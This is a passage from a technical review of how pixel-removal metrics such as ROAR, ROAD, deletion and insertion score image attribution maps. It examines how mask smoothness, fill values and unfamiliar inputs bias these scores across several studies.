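$$x=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{p\in D}x_p+\frac{1}{12}\sum_{q\in G}x_q.$$

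Here $D$ contains the four direct neighbours and $G$ the four diagonal ones. A direct neighbour has twice the weight of a diagonal one, and the eight weights add up to one. Suppose a missing pixel lies just to the right of a vertical edge, with brightness 0.2 on the left of the edge and 0.8 on the right. Three of its direct neighbours and two of its diagonal neighbours have brightness 0.8, and the other three have 0.2. The formula gives $2.6/6+2.0/12=0.6$, below the true 0.8. Away from edges the error is usually smaller.

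If a neighbour is also missing, its value becomes another unknown. A thousand missing pixels produce a thousand linked equations, which a computer can solve quickly because each involves only nine pixels. Rong and colleagues then add a little random noise so that a network cannot detect the exact averages.

This filling made the tests agree better. With retraining and a constant fill, the two removal orders' rankings of eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of −0.01. With neighbour filling, it rose to 0.61. Neighbour filling also raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining, from 0.15 to 0.84 for one removal order and from 0.09 to 0.94 for the other. Rong and colleagues use this second agreement to argue for skipping retraining, which cut the time for one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

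But neighbour filling cannot restore information that only the missing pixels contained. In the earlier redundancy notation, removing pixels $R$ and leaving $S$ loses $I(R;Y\mid S)$ bits of label information. ROAD computes its fill from $S$ and random noise, so that loss stays the same. The fill for an isolated pixel is close to the original value, but a solid hole gets a smooth surface interpolated from its edges, without any eye, beak or wing bar that was there. A contiguous mask therefore still tends to do more damage than a scattered one.

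Solid holes may also be easier to detect. Rong and colleagues tested how well the filling hides a mask by removing randomly chosen pixels, which are mostly scattered at low removal rates. A large patch without texture could be much more noticeable in a detailed photograph. If so, ROAD would hide the masks of grainy maps better than those of smooth ones.

### What filtering a map cannot do

Song and colleagues, whose argument had circulated since 2023 and reached a workshop of the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, asked whether a map could score better under ROAR without containing anything new about the model. They write $Z$ for everything on the model's side, meaning the trained classifier and the choice of attribution method, and $A$ for the map that results from $Z$ and the image $X$. A filter turns $A$ into a new map $\tilde{A}$. It may use random numbers, but it has no access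 to the image, the label or the model except through $A$. The data processing inequality then says

$$I(Z;\tilde{A}\mid X)\le I(Z;A\mid X).$$

This holds because anyone who has the plain map can compute the filtered one. The condition on $X$ matters because a map depends on both the image and the model, and the comparison concerns what can be learned about the model from a map of a given image.

The inequality does not determine how a filter affects the ROAR score, which depends on $I(X';Y)$. Song and colleagues constructed a case in which a filter improves the score without adding any information about the model.

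### The two-pixel counterexample

The example uses images of two independent pixels, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is the first pixel, so $Y=X_1$. The variable $Z$ is the index of the pixel that the map marks as more important. It is 1 or 2 with equal probability, independently of the image. The map is $(2,1)$ if $Z=1$ and $(1,2)$ if $Z=2$, so it determines $Z$ and carries one bit of information about the model.

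At a drop rate of 50%, ROAR sets the higher-ranked pixel to zero. Three masked images are possible:

| Masked image | Probability | Chance that the label is 1 | Accuracy of the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| (0, 1) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

The best possible accuracy is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot1=75\%$. The remaining uncertainty about the label is $\tfrac12\times0.811+\tfrac14\times1+\tfrac14\times0=0.656$ bits. Since the label has one bit of entropy, the masked image carries about 0.34 bits about it.

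Suppose a filter replaces the map $(A_1,A_2)$ with $(A_1+A_2,\;A_1+A_2-\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The two original scores always add up to 3, so the new map is always $(3,3-\varepsilon)$. It no longer depends on $Z$, and its information about the model's side falls from one bit to zero. ROAR now removes the first pixel every time. The remaining pixel is independent of the label, so label information falls from 0.34 bits to zero and the best accuracy falls from 75% to 50%. The filtered map therefore gets a better ROAR score than the original, even though it is useless as an explanation.

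The proof is correct, but the filter improves the score only because $\varepsilon$ always breaks the tie in favour of the pixel that determines the label. If $\varepsilon$ were subtracted from the first score instead, ROAR would always remove the second pixel and accuracy would rise to 100%. Breaking the tie with a coin toss for each image would leave accuracy at exactly 75%. The averaging destroys the information about the model, but only the tie-break changes the score. The example therefore proves that a ROAR score can improve as a map loses information, but it gives no reason to expect smooth maps to benefit.

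The calculation also draws a new $Z$ for each image, whereas a real ROAR run uses one model and one attribution method throughout. If $Z$ is always 1, the plain map already removes the first pixel and the filter changes nothing. If $Z$ is always 2, the filter moves importance from the second pixel to the first, which lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%. If the model relied on the second pixel, perhaps because its training had gone wrong, the filtered map would get the best possible score despite being wrong about the model, and the correct plain map would get the worst.

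### Blurring real maps

Song and colleagues tested whether smoothing has this effect in practice by filtering attribution maps on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CUB-200. They used two mild filters, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one pixel and a maximum filter that took the highest score in a 3×3 square.

They used a ResNet18 for the two sets of small images and a ResNet50 for the birds. The maps included the gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, Grad-CAM and a Sobel edge map, mostly with squared scores. They tested drop rates of 10%, 30% and 50% and averaged each result over five trials. Three datasets, nine maps and three drop rates give 81 comparisons between a plain map and its filtered version. The filter lowered accuracy, and so improved the score, in almost all of them:

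| Test | Gaussian blur | Maximum filter |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

If filtering had no effect, we would expect about 40 of the 81 comparisons to show an improvement. The comparisons are not independent, because many share a dataset, the 10% masks lie inside the 30% masks, and several methods build on the same gradients. A standard significance test would therefore overstate the evidence. Still, the consistency across three datasets and two quite different filters is hard to attribute to chance.

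The counts record only the direction of each change, and Song and colleagues note that individual differences can be small. The filters had their strongest effect on CUB-200, which is a little surprising because a one-pixel blur covers a smaller part of a large bird photograph than of a 32×32 image. A likely reason is that scattered masks do so little damage to large photographs that even slightly more compact masks improve the score.

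ROAD did not reduce the effect. Its counts are slightly higher than ROAR's, although it greatly reduces mask leakage. Blurring could also lower accuracy by making masks less informative about the class, but if that were the main cause of the ROAR result, the effect should shrink under ROAD. Song and colleagues describe training settings for their ROAD experiments, which suggests that they retrained networks on the filled images. Their counts may therefore not apply to the faster version of ROAD, which uses the original network.

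The exception was Grad-CAM, for which filtering gave inconclusive results on every dataset and at every drop rate. In a ResNet50 with a 224×224 input, a Grad-CAM map has 7×7 cells before enlargement, so each cell covers about 32×32 pixels of the final map. A one-pixel blur hardly changes such a map or its masks. Song and colleagues found that the filters also had less effect on the total variation of Grad-CAM's masks, which fits their view that the gain comes from mask shape. Grad-CAM would also be an exception if blurring worked by removing noise, because a map enlarged from a coarse grid has little pixel-level noise.

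### Total variation and accuracy

Song and colleagues also compared the unfiltered maps with each other. For each dataset and drop rate, they plotted retrained accuracy against the average total variation of the masks and fitted a straight line. Maps with smoother masks had lower accuracy, and so better scores. The coefficient of determination, $R^2$, which is the share of the variation in accuracy that the line accounts for, was high throughout:

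| Share of pixels removed | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The smoothness of a method's masks alone therefore predicted its ROAR score fairly well. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* had reported a similar split on CIFAR-10 in 2021. Removing up to 70% of the pixels lowered accuracy for Grad-CAM and three other methods, but not for integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or one other method.

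Each regression has few points, one for each attribution method. With nine points, an $R^2$ of 0.82 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.96, and that calculation treats related methods as independent. The nine values in the table are also not independent confirmations, since the same methods appear in all of them.

The regression also does not establish whether smoothness causes the better scores. VarGrad differs from the plain gradient in more than texture, and it may produce smoother masks because it locates the important region more reliably. A faithful method would then have both low total variation and a good score, and the regression would give the same result. The filtering experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the map while keeping the model, images and attribution method fixed.

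At least one result is not what the regression would predict. When Rong and colleagues retrained on CIFAR-10 with neighbour filling, plain integrated gradients ranked above both its SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad versions, in both removal orders. Those two techniques gave the most compact masks in the 2018 ImageNet experiments. Rong and colleagues did not report total variation, so the masks may have looked different on small images. But if the masks were again more compact, smoothness was not enough to produce a higher ranking.

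### Noise reduction also loses information

The filtering experiment is strong evidence that a map with a better ROAR score does not necessarily contain more information about the model. The data processing inequality does not support the stronger conclusion that the filtered maps were less faithful and that ROAR scored them too highly.

Averaging can make a ranking more accurate when a map's errors are independent, as in the earlier example, and the gain can be large. Suppose that two regions have true importance 1 and 0 and that the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. Comparing one pixel from each region ranks them correctly 76% of the time. Comparing the averages of nine pixels from each region ranks them correctly 98% of the time, even though averaging loses the individual pixel values.

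Noise reduction can therefore lose information and still make a map more faithful. The inequality applies to the whole map, but a mask keeps only a small part of the map's information. A blur can move information from neighbouring pixels' scores into each pixel's ranking, so the filtered map's mask may contain more information about the model than the plain map's mask. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the inequality does not determine which masked image is more informative, because neither is a processed version of the other.

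The Gaussian blur may not lose any information. In exact arithmetic, a blur with a standard deviation of one pixel shrinks the finest checkerboard pattern to about 0.0002 of its original strength, but it reduces no pattern to zero, so it can be undone. Song and colleagues looked for filters that improve the score while strictly reducing information about the model, and they treat the reduction as built into the filters. For the Gaussian blur, the data processing inequality guarantees only that information does not increase. The maximum filter does lose information, because different maps can give the same filtered result.

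Noise reduction cannot explain all the results, though. Song and colleagues list ten maps, two of which, random pixels and the Sobel edge map, do not use the model. If their count covers nine of the ten, it must include at least one model-free map, which accounts for nine of the 81 comparisons. Gaussian blur failed to improve the ROAR score in only five of the 81, so it must have improved that map's score in at least four of its nine comparisons. Under ROAD it failed in three, so it must have improved that map's score in at least six of nine. The true numbers are probably higher, since some of the failures were on Grad-CAM maps.

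A Sobel map doesn't estimate what the model used, so blurring it cannot make such an estimate less noisy. Blurring does widen thin edge lines into bands, and masking these bands removes more of the object. Given this and the damage done by random rectangles, the best explanation for at least part of the gain is that the test favours compact masks. The published counts don't show how much of the gain for real attribution maps comes from mask shape and how much from noise reduction.

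### Current use and a test without masks

Song and colleagues advise evaluators to report the total variation of the masks next to the ROAR or ROAD score, so that readers can see when a method wins with smoother masks. They do not recommend giving up either metric. Even in the 2026 version, their experiments cover only two ResNets, a mid-2010s architecture, and do not show how large the effect is for vision transformers.

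*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still used ROAD, testing three ImageNet classifiers with it because ordinary insertion and deletion can leak information through the pattern of removed pixels. Its new method had the best combined score on all three, and the standard deviation of the scores across three random seeds was at most 0.003. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the stable scores don't rule out a preference for smooth masks, which would be just as consistent across seeds.

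Eval-X, another variant, could even strengthen the preference for smooth maps. It replaces ROAR's many retrained networks with a single network trained on images in which each pixel is randomly masked with a probability of 50%. These training images contain many scattered holes and very few large solid ones, so the network may classify images much more accurately under the masks of grainy maps than under those of smooth maps.

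*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024), which shares an author with the study of blurred maps, attributes part of the problem to how these tests remove pixels. Each pixel stays intact until it is removed, and a single remaining pixel may be enough to tell two classes apart. In the paper's simplified model, accuracy falls only once a mask has removed every useful pixel. Suppose that two images differ by 1 in the first pixel and by 2 in the second. A map with scores of 1 and 2 matches the difference, and a map with scores of 2 and 1 does not, but ROAR scores them equally because accuracy falls only after both pixels are removed. The model also suggests that grainy maps do badly because they leave useful pixels in every part of the object.

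GOAR subtracts the attribution map itself from the image instead of using a mask, so the values in the map matter as well as their order. Subtraction alone would leave a visible trace that a retrained network could use to identify the class, so Park and colleagues add a little noise and then use a diffusion model, a generative network that removes noise from images, to make the result look natural again. They then retrain and count every image that any retrained network has misclassified so far.

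Without a mask, smooth maps lose the advantage they gain from solid holes, but smoothness could still affect the score. Subtracting a grainy map leaves fine speckle in the image. A diffusion model removes such speckle, so it may undo much of the change made by a grainy map while keeping the broad change made by a smooth one.

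## Networks that are not retrained: unnatural inputs and reversals of the preference

ROAR and ROAD reward compact masks fairly consistently. Deletion and insertion query the original network, which has not adapted to masked images, so the preference for smooth maps can shrink, vanish or reverse. A masked image can be out-of-distribution, meaning so unlike the training images that the network's output for it may be arbitrary.

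In Hooker and colleagues' test with 90% of the pixels replaced at random, the unfamiliarity of the altered images accounted for most of the original network's fall in accuracy. Without retraining, a score can therefore fall because evidence was lost or because the input is unfamiliar. These two causes have opposite effects when contiguous and scattered masks are compared, because a contiguous mask removes more information and a scattered mask disturbs more of the remaining image.

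### What holes do to a convolutional network

A convolutional network first applies small filters at regularly spaced positions across the image. In ResNet50, these filters cover 7×7 pixels. If a mask removes 10% of the pixels at random, the chance that a given 7×7 window contains no removed pixels is $0.9^{49}$, or about 0.6%, so nearly every first-layer output changes. A solid 71×71 square removes the same share of a 224×224 image but overlaps only about 12% of the windows, leaving the other 88% of first-layer outputs unchanged.

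An isolated hole also creates an abrupt jump in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Thousands of these jumps add a strong high-frequency pattern, which activates filters that detect edges and fine texture. People can still recognise a bird through scattered grey dots, but a network trained only on clean photographs never had to learn to ignore them. A solid patch adds far fewer jumps, but its outline and flat shape may resemble an object, such as the balloon that worried Petsiuk and colleagues.

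The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) similarly argues that if removing pixels only destroyed information, a random order should on average be the least effective. In practice, random removal can change a network's classification more than orderly removal does, because the pattern of holes adds information of its own. An attribution map can therefore score worse than random pixels even if it explains the network no worse than a random map would.

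Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) gave examples of this added information in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out 16×16 patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded a ResNet-50's predictions. When they removed a random half of each image, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A photograph of a flatworm with random patches missing was classified as a crossword puzzle, whose grid the black squares resemble. The predictions also changed quickly when they removed the least relevant patches first, so lost evidence was an unlikely cause. Once a quarter of the image was missing, the network's new predictions mostly had little to do with the original class.

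As a check, Jain and colleagues retrained the network on images with a random half of the patches blacked out. Its predictions then changed much less under masking, which supports the view that unfamiliarity had caused most of the earlier changes.

They also measured how this affects evaluation by removing the patches ranked highest by four maps: LIME maps of the ResNet-50, of a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, and of a different kind of network, plus a random map. Removal changed the ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate for all four. When removal disturbs the network this much, the test cannot distinguish a real explanation from a random one, let alone detect a modest difference in faithfulness.

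These experiments do not compare one solid block with the same number of separate patches, so they leave open how much the arrangement matters.

### Random maps in two arrangements

*Saliency strikes back* tested the arrangement more directly in 2024. Its smooth random maps each contained one soft bump, a two-dimensional Gaussian, at a random position in an otherwise empty map. For the scattered versions, it moved the pixels of the bump to random positions in another empty map. The values were the same and neither kind of map used the model, so the only difference was the arrangement. The average scores over 1,000 maps of each kind, with the plain gradient for comparison, were as follows:

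| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion | μFidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth random | 0.205 | 0.187 | −0.018 | 0.140 |
| Scattered random | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.041 | 0.310 |
| Plain gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.189 | 0.390 |

Deletion clearly favoured the scattered maps, the opposite of the ROAR result, in which random rectangles did far more damage than random pixels. Arrangement also affected the deletion score much more than any connection to the model did. Scattering the values improved the score by 0.067, while replacing the scattered random map with the plain gradient improved it by only another 0.011.

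Insertion favoured the smooth maps, but by only 0.008. The paper gives no error margins for this comparison, but because scores lie between 0 and 1, the standard error of the difference between two of these averages is at most about 0.017 with 1,000 independent maps of each kind. The deletion gap is four times that limit, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The insertion gap is less than half the limit and could easily be due to chance.

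*Saliency strikes back* uses insertion minus deletion as its main faithfulness score and concludes from the table that this score has no apparent bias. Smooth random maps gained no advantage, but the score favoured scattered maps by 0.059, so it is not neutral. That gap is more than half the gain of 0.10 that the plain gradient got from the paper's own filtering method.

The paper also applied a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, to finished maps from seven gradient-based methods. Insertion minus deletion rose for five of them, fell for one and stayed the same for one. For each method, the paper used the filter strength that scored best on a separate set of images, so the result shows what a well-chosen filter can do, not what any blur would do. Filtering real maps usually improved their scores, but smooth random maps scored worse than scattered ones, and a general preference for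 smoothness would not produce both results.

### How tied pixels affect the comparison

Most pixels in these random maps have a score of zero, and a removal test must still put them in some order. *Saliency strikes back* does not specify how it ordered them. If the bump covers only a small part of the image, the order of the tied pixels determines most of both curves.

Deletion and insertion produce matching pictures when they use the same fill value, so a completely random removal order would give them equal expected scores over a full run, however the network responds to unnatural images. *Saliency strikes back* used zero as the fill value for both tests, and its scattered maps scored 0.138 on deletion and 0.179 on insertion, so the removal order was probably not completely random.

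Many programs leave tied values in storage order, which for an image means row by row. This would explain the gap. Under deletion, a scattered map first puts specks all over the photograph, and the class score collapses early. Under insertion, the specks come back first and contribute little. The remaining pixels then return in complete rows, so the restored part of the photograph has no holes. The scattering therefore lowers the class score only under deletion, where a lower class score counts as a better result.

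Row-by-row ordering would also explain why the two kinds of map scored so closely on insertion. Once the pixels of the bump are in place, both maps would restore the remaining rows in the same order, so the insertion comparison would reveal very little about the effect of smoothness. This ordering is inferred from the scores and is not documented, but it is a good reason to give the deletion result more weight than the insertion result.

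### μFidelity

μFidelity works differently from deletion and insertion. It chooses many random subsets of pixels, replaces each subset with the fill value, and records how far the class score drops. It then computes the correlation between these drops and the total attribution of the pixels in each subset. The correlation is high if removing pixels with a high total attribution causes a large drop.

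A map unrelated to the model should have a correlation near zero, but the scattered random maps averaged 0.310, about four fifths of the plain gradient's 0.390. Varying subset sizes could explain this. Larger subsets cause larger drops and tend to have a higher total attribution, even if the map is random. The total follows subset size closely when the values are scattered, but when they form a single bump, it depends mainly on how many of the pixels fall on the bump, so the correlation is weaker. If every subset contained the same number of pixels, both kinds of random map should score close to zero on average.

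*Saliency strikes back* describes μFidelity as strongly biased towards fine detail and gives this as the reason filtering hardly changed its μFidelity scores. The random maps support that description. But if subset size produces the bias, it could arise even if the network did not react to high-frequency patterns at all.

### Why deletion and insertion disagree

Deletion rewards a map whose top-ranked pixels leave damaging holes, while insertion rewards one whose top-ranked pixels the network can use on their own. The two causes of a score drop therefore have these effects:

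| Cause of a lower class score | Map favoured by deletion | Map favoured by insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Lost information | Smooth, because a solid hole removes more | Scattered, because spread-out pixels preserve more of the whole image |
| Unfamiliar pattern | Scattered, because specks disturb the network | Smooth, because an intact region is easier to recognise than specks |

If unfamiliar patterns have the largest effect on the output of a network that has not been retrained, grainy maps should score well on deletion and badly on insertion. Several comparisons of real attribution maps have found this result.

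Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *Poly-CAM*, ran both tests on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a blurred copy of the image as the fill. Some of their scores were:

| Method | VGG16 insertion | VGG16 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | ResNet50 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Input × gradient | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
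| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| RISE | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.33 |

Integrated gradients and input × gradient, which multiplies each pixel by its derivative, produce the grainiest maps here. They had the best deletion scores on both networks and the worst insertion scores. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score hides most of this disagreement between the two tests. On ResNet50, the result is 0.36 for integrated gradients and 0.39 for RISE, although the two methods differ by 0.12 or more on each test.

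Englebert and colleagues attribute the pattern to how gradient methods select pixels. These methods pick the pixels to which the output is most sensitive, so removing them lowers the score, but those pixels alone are not enough for the network to recognise the object. This account, which does not refer to mask shape, may well be part of the explanation, but comparing different methods cannot separate this effect from that of scattering.

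*Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of smoothness. Many convolutional networks shrink an image by moving a filter two pixels at a time. Some pixels then pass through more of the filter's weights than others, which produces a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. One of the paper's remedies averages four copies of the gradient, each shifted by zero or one pixel along each axis. This makes the maps smoother without changing the network or its predictions.

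For maps computed with DeepLift, which compares a network's activations with those on a reference image, this averaging raised the insertion score by 0.84% and the deletion score by 16.2%, so it helped slightly on insertion and hurt on deletion. The percentages make the contrast look larger than it is because deletion scores are much smaller to begin with. At scores close to the best in the paper, about 0.7 for insertion and 0.045 for deletion, both changes are less than 0.01.

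The best scores show the asymmetry more clearly. Herdt and colleagues computed maps with three methods on ordinary ResNet34 and ResNet50 networks, using many layers and several ways of removing the checkerboard. In all six combinations of method and network, a smoothed variant had the best insertion score and the original network had the best deletion score. The best deletion scores also came from earlier layers, whose maps have finer detail.

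They suggest that the deletion scores are worse because the checkerboard may be real. Because of the uneven filter steps, the network may depend more on some pixels than on their neighbours, and an unsmoothed map shows which ones. In that case, the smoothed map should score worse. An unwanted preference for scattered masks would lead to the same scores, so the experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations.

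Filtering gradients has a similar effect when noise is the fill value. *Saliency strikes back* filtered the gradients behind seven methods and repeated both tests with random noise in place of removed pixels. Insertion improved for six methods, by up to 0.10. Deletion got worse for five and better for one, with no change larger than 0.03. Gong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they averaged gradient maps within square patches. The plain gradient's insertion score improved, and the deletion scores of all four methods they tested got worse.

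Rankings can reverse almost completely between deletion and insertion tests. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) tested six methods on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the mean as the fill value. On an ordinary ResNet18, Grad-CAM was the only method that did worse than a map of random noise on deletion, and the only one that did better on insertion. The role of smoothness in this result is unclear, because the Grad-CAM maps came from the network's first convolutional layer instead of the last and so were not the usual broad blobs.

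Nielsen and colleagues blame the contradiction on replaced pixels of a kind absent from the network's training data, and they doubt that either test is reliable. They stopped both tests after 45% of the pixels, so deletion measured the effect of removing the top-ranked pixels and insertion measured the effect of showing little else. We should expect some disagreement between these tests even from a network that handles masked images well, because a map can identify pixels that are necessary for a prediction without identifying a set that is sufficient.

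### How much of each score comes from unnatural images

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how far the masked images in each test are from the training data. They used the distance between the network's internal representation of each image and that of the nearest training image. A large distance means the image is unfamiliar to that network, however it looks to a person. Their ResNet50 experiments covered 14,000 attribution maps and eleven fill values.

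About 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, whereas about 80% of the deletion score came from images close to the training data. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill, so it favours maps that restore something recognisable in the fewest steps. Picard and colleagues say this is why insertion rankings changed little with the fill value, while deletion rankings changed a lot. They did not compare smooth maps with grainy ones, but a smooth map restores an intact region early, which should help bring the input back close to the training data.

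The deletion result is less reassuring than it sounds. Most of the area under a deletion curve accumulates before the class probability collapses, while the image is still nearly intact, so most of the score comes from fairly natural images almost by construction. An earlier collapse gives a better score, and scattered holes can cause an earlier collapse by making the image unfamiliar.

An ideal fill value would remove the information in a pixel and keep the image close to the training data, but Picard and colleagues found a trade-off between these aims. Fill values that reduced the network's class outputs more also moved the images out of distribution faster. Even images made entirely of fill were not neutral, since the ResNet50 assigned most of them to some class with high confidence.

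### Fill values and mask shape

The row of correlated pixels from the redundancy calculation can show how fill values interact with mask shape. Each pixel has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95 with its neighbour. The average squared change in a removed pixel depends on the fill as follows:

| Fill value | Isolated pixel | Middle pixel of a block of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.00 |
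| Independent noise with the same variance | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Blur (average of the 11 original pixels centred on it) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Best estimate from the surviving pixels | 0.05 | 0.25 |

With a constant fill, a scattered mask covers the image in specks that stand out sharply from their neighbours. In a solid region, most removed pixels lie next to others of the same colour, so abrupt changes in colour occur only along the edge. Filling with zero is the same as filling with the mean if the evaluator has shifted the pixel values to average zero. If zero means black, the average change is larger and the specks are more conspicuous. Constant fills should therefore give scattered masks a large advantage on deletion, as they did with the random maps.

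Replacing pixels with noise changes each one by twice as much on average as replacing them with the mean. With noise, contiguous masks add high-frequency detail too, but that detail stays inside the masked region, while scattered noise affects nearly every filter window. Noise should therefore still favour scattered masks on deletion, but it is hard to predict by how much compared with a constant fill.

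Replacing an isolated pixel with its blurred value changes it less than a tenth as much as replacing it with the mean. Blur also adds no sharp edges around a solid region, which is why Englebert and colleagues prefer it to a uniform colour. But blur leaves colours and broad shapes in place, so it should reduce both the disturbance from scattered masks and the loss of information from contiguous ones. The calculation does not determine which reduction is larger. In their experiments, the grainy gradient maps still had the best deletion scores with a blurred fill. Either small changes at thousands of pixels are enough to disrupt the network's output, or those maps do find fine details that affect it.

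Of the fills in the table, only the one estimated from the remaining pixels, as in ROAD, depends on mask shape. Its average error is five times as large in the middle of the block as at an isolated pixel, so the advantage on deletion should shift to contiguous masks, even without retraining.

Inpainting models generate plausible content for missing regions and can restore even large ones. Picard and colleagues give an example in which one map selected random pixels and another selected a more structured set. A diffusion model filled both masks so well that the two images had the same content and would receive similar deletion scores. Mask shape then has almost no effect, but only because hardly any information is missing.

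Their other example is a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A faithful map ranks the snow highest, so deletion removes it first, but the inpainting model paints new snow in its place. The class score stays high, and the faithful map scores poorly. Inpainting can remove the preference for one arrangement but introduce an error that depends on what the classifier uses.

### Transformers that drop patches

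A vision transformer does not need a fill value. It cuts the image into patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also records where the patch was. The network then processes the tokens as a set. An evaluator can remove a patch by leaving out its token, so no black square, artificial edge or crossword pattern enters the network. Patches cannot be left out of a convolutional network's input in this way, because its filters need a complete grid of pixels.

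In 2022, Jain and colleagues compared a small transformer, ViT-S, with the ResNet-50. The transformer's prediction stayed the same even when large parts of the image were removed by dropping tokens. When the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the original one. Retraining the transformer with half of the patches missing made little difference, which suggests that images with dropped patches were not very unusual inputs for the original model.

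On the transformer, the removal test could also distinguish between maps. Removing the transformer's own top-ranked LIME patches changed its predictions fastest, followed by removing the top-ranked patches of an identical transformer trained from a different random start. Removing the patches ranked highest by the ResNet's map or the random map had little effect. On the ResNet-50, the test could not distinguish the same four kinds of map.

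With so little disturbance from unfamiliar inputs, lost information should again be the main cause of a score drop. Removing a block of adjacent patches should then lower the score more than removing the same number of scattered patches, so deletion would favour smooth maps, much as ROAR does. Jain and colleagues did not test this. Dropping patches also makes the test less sensitive to fine differences between maps. With 16×16 patches, speckle within a patch no longer affects the shape of the mask, which depends only on which whole patches are removed.

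The benefit comes from dropping tokens, not simply from using a transformer. When Picard and colleagues instead gave a ViT images with some pixels replaced by a fill value, the deletion rankings depended on the fill as much as they had with the ResNet50, and the insertion rankings were slightly less stable than with the ResNet50.

### The direction of the preference by protocol

In the table below, "measured" means that an experiment compared random masks or maps in different arrangements, or filtered finished maps without using the model or the image. "Inferred" entries are based on comparisons between attribution methods, on maps recomputed from altered gradients, or on reasoning about the fill value. Most of the experiments used ResNets, so the direction of the preference may differ for newer networks.

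| Protocol | Maps favoured | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR, mean fill | Smooth | Measured | Random rectangles and filtered maps |
| ROAD, neighbour fill | Smooth | Measured | Filtered maps, apparently with retraining |
| ROAD without retraining | Smooth | Inferred | Neighbour filling repairs isolated holes best |
| Deletion, zero fill | Scattered | Measured | Random maps in *Saliency strikes back* |
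| Deletion, noise fill | Scattered | Inferred | Filtered gradients in *Saliency strikes back* |
| Deletion, blurred fill | Scattered | Inferred | Methods compared by Englebert and colleagues |
| Deletion, inpainted fill | Neither | Inferred | One example from Picard and colleagues |
| Deletion, dropped transformer patches | Smooth | Inferred | Lost information without a fill value |
| Insertion, zero fill | Smooth, very slightly | Measured, but possibly chance | Random maps in *Saliency strikes back* |
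| Insertion, noise fill | Smooth | Inferred | Filtered gradients in *Saliency strikes back* |
| Insertion, blurred start | Smooth | Inferred | Englebert and colleagues; Herdt and colleagues |
| Insertion minus deletion, zero fill | Scattered among random maps; smooth for five of seven real methods | Measured | Random and filtered maps in *Saliency strikes back* |
| μFidelity | Scattered | Measured | Random maps in *Saliency strikes back* |

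## When perturbation metrics judge perturbation methods

Occlusion and RISE produce smooth maps, and they also work much like the removal metrics that judge them. When one of these maps beats a grainy gradient map, the reason could be its smoothness, the similarity between the method and the test, or greater faithfulness. The worry about similarity is that the evaluation is circular:

1. A fixed-network removal test measures how the model's output responds when pixels are replaced.
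2. Occlusion and RISE compute their maps by replacing pixels and measuring how the same model's output responds.
3. A method that estimates the quantity a test measures should score well on that test, even if this quantity differs from what the model used on the intact image.
4. A high score for Occlusion or RISE may therefore reflect a shared procedure and not better insight into the model.

The first two premises describe the procedures, so any dispute is about the third. The argument is weaker against ROAR because ROAR evaluates a different network from the one the attribution method queried.

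Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion metrics in the same 2018 paper as RISE, a perturbation-based method, and RISE scored best on both. RISE dims pixels towards zero and the deletion metric sets them to zero, so both use the same fill value. In *Believe The HiPe*, Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021) presented another perturbation-based method, HiPe, which had the best insertion scores in their comparison. They wrote that they would expect this, because HiPe perturbs the input in much the same way as the metrics do. *Saliency strikes back* suggests that this similarity may be one reason why perturbation-based methods tend to outperform gradient-based ones, and gives Occlusion and deletion as an example.

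### How RISE builds a smooth map

RISE scores a pixel $\lambda$ by the average class score over masked images in which that pixel survives. For an image $x$ and a random mask $M$,

$$S(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x\odot M)\mid M(\lambda)=1\right]\approx\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(x\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each pixel by its mask value. The estimate on the right comes from these steps:

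1. Fill a 7×7 grid with zeros and ones, each with probability one half.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which gives values between 0 and 1 and no sharp edges.
3. Crop the enlarged grid to 224×224 pixels at a random offset.
4. Multiply the image by this mask and record the class score.
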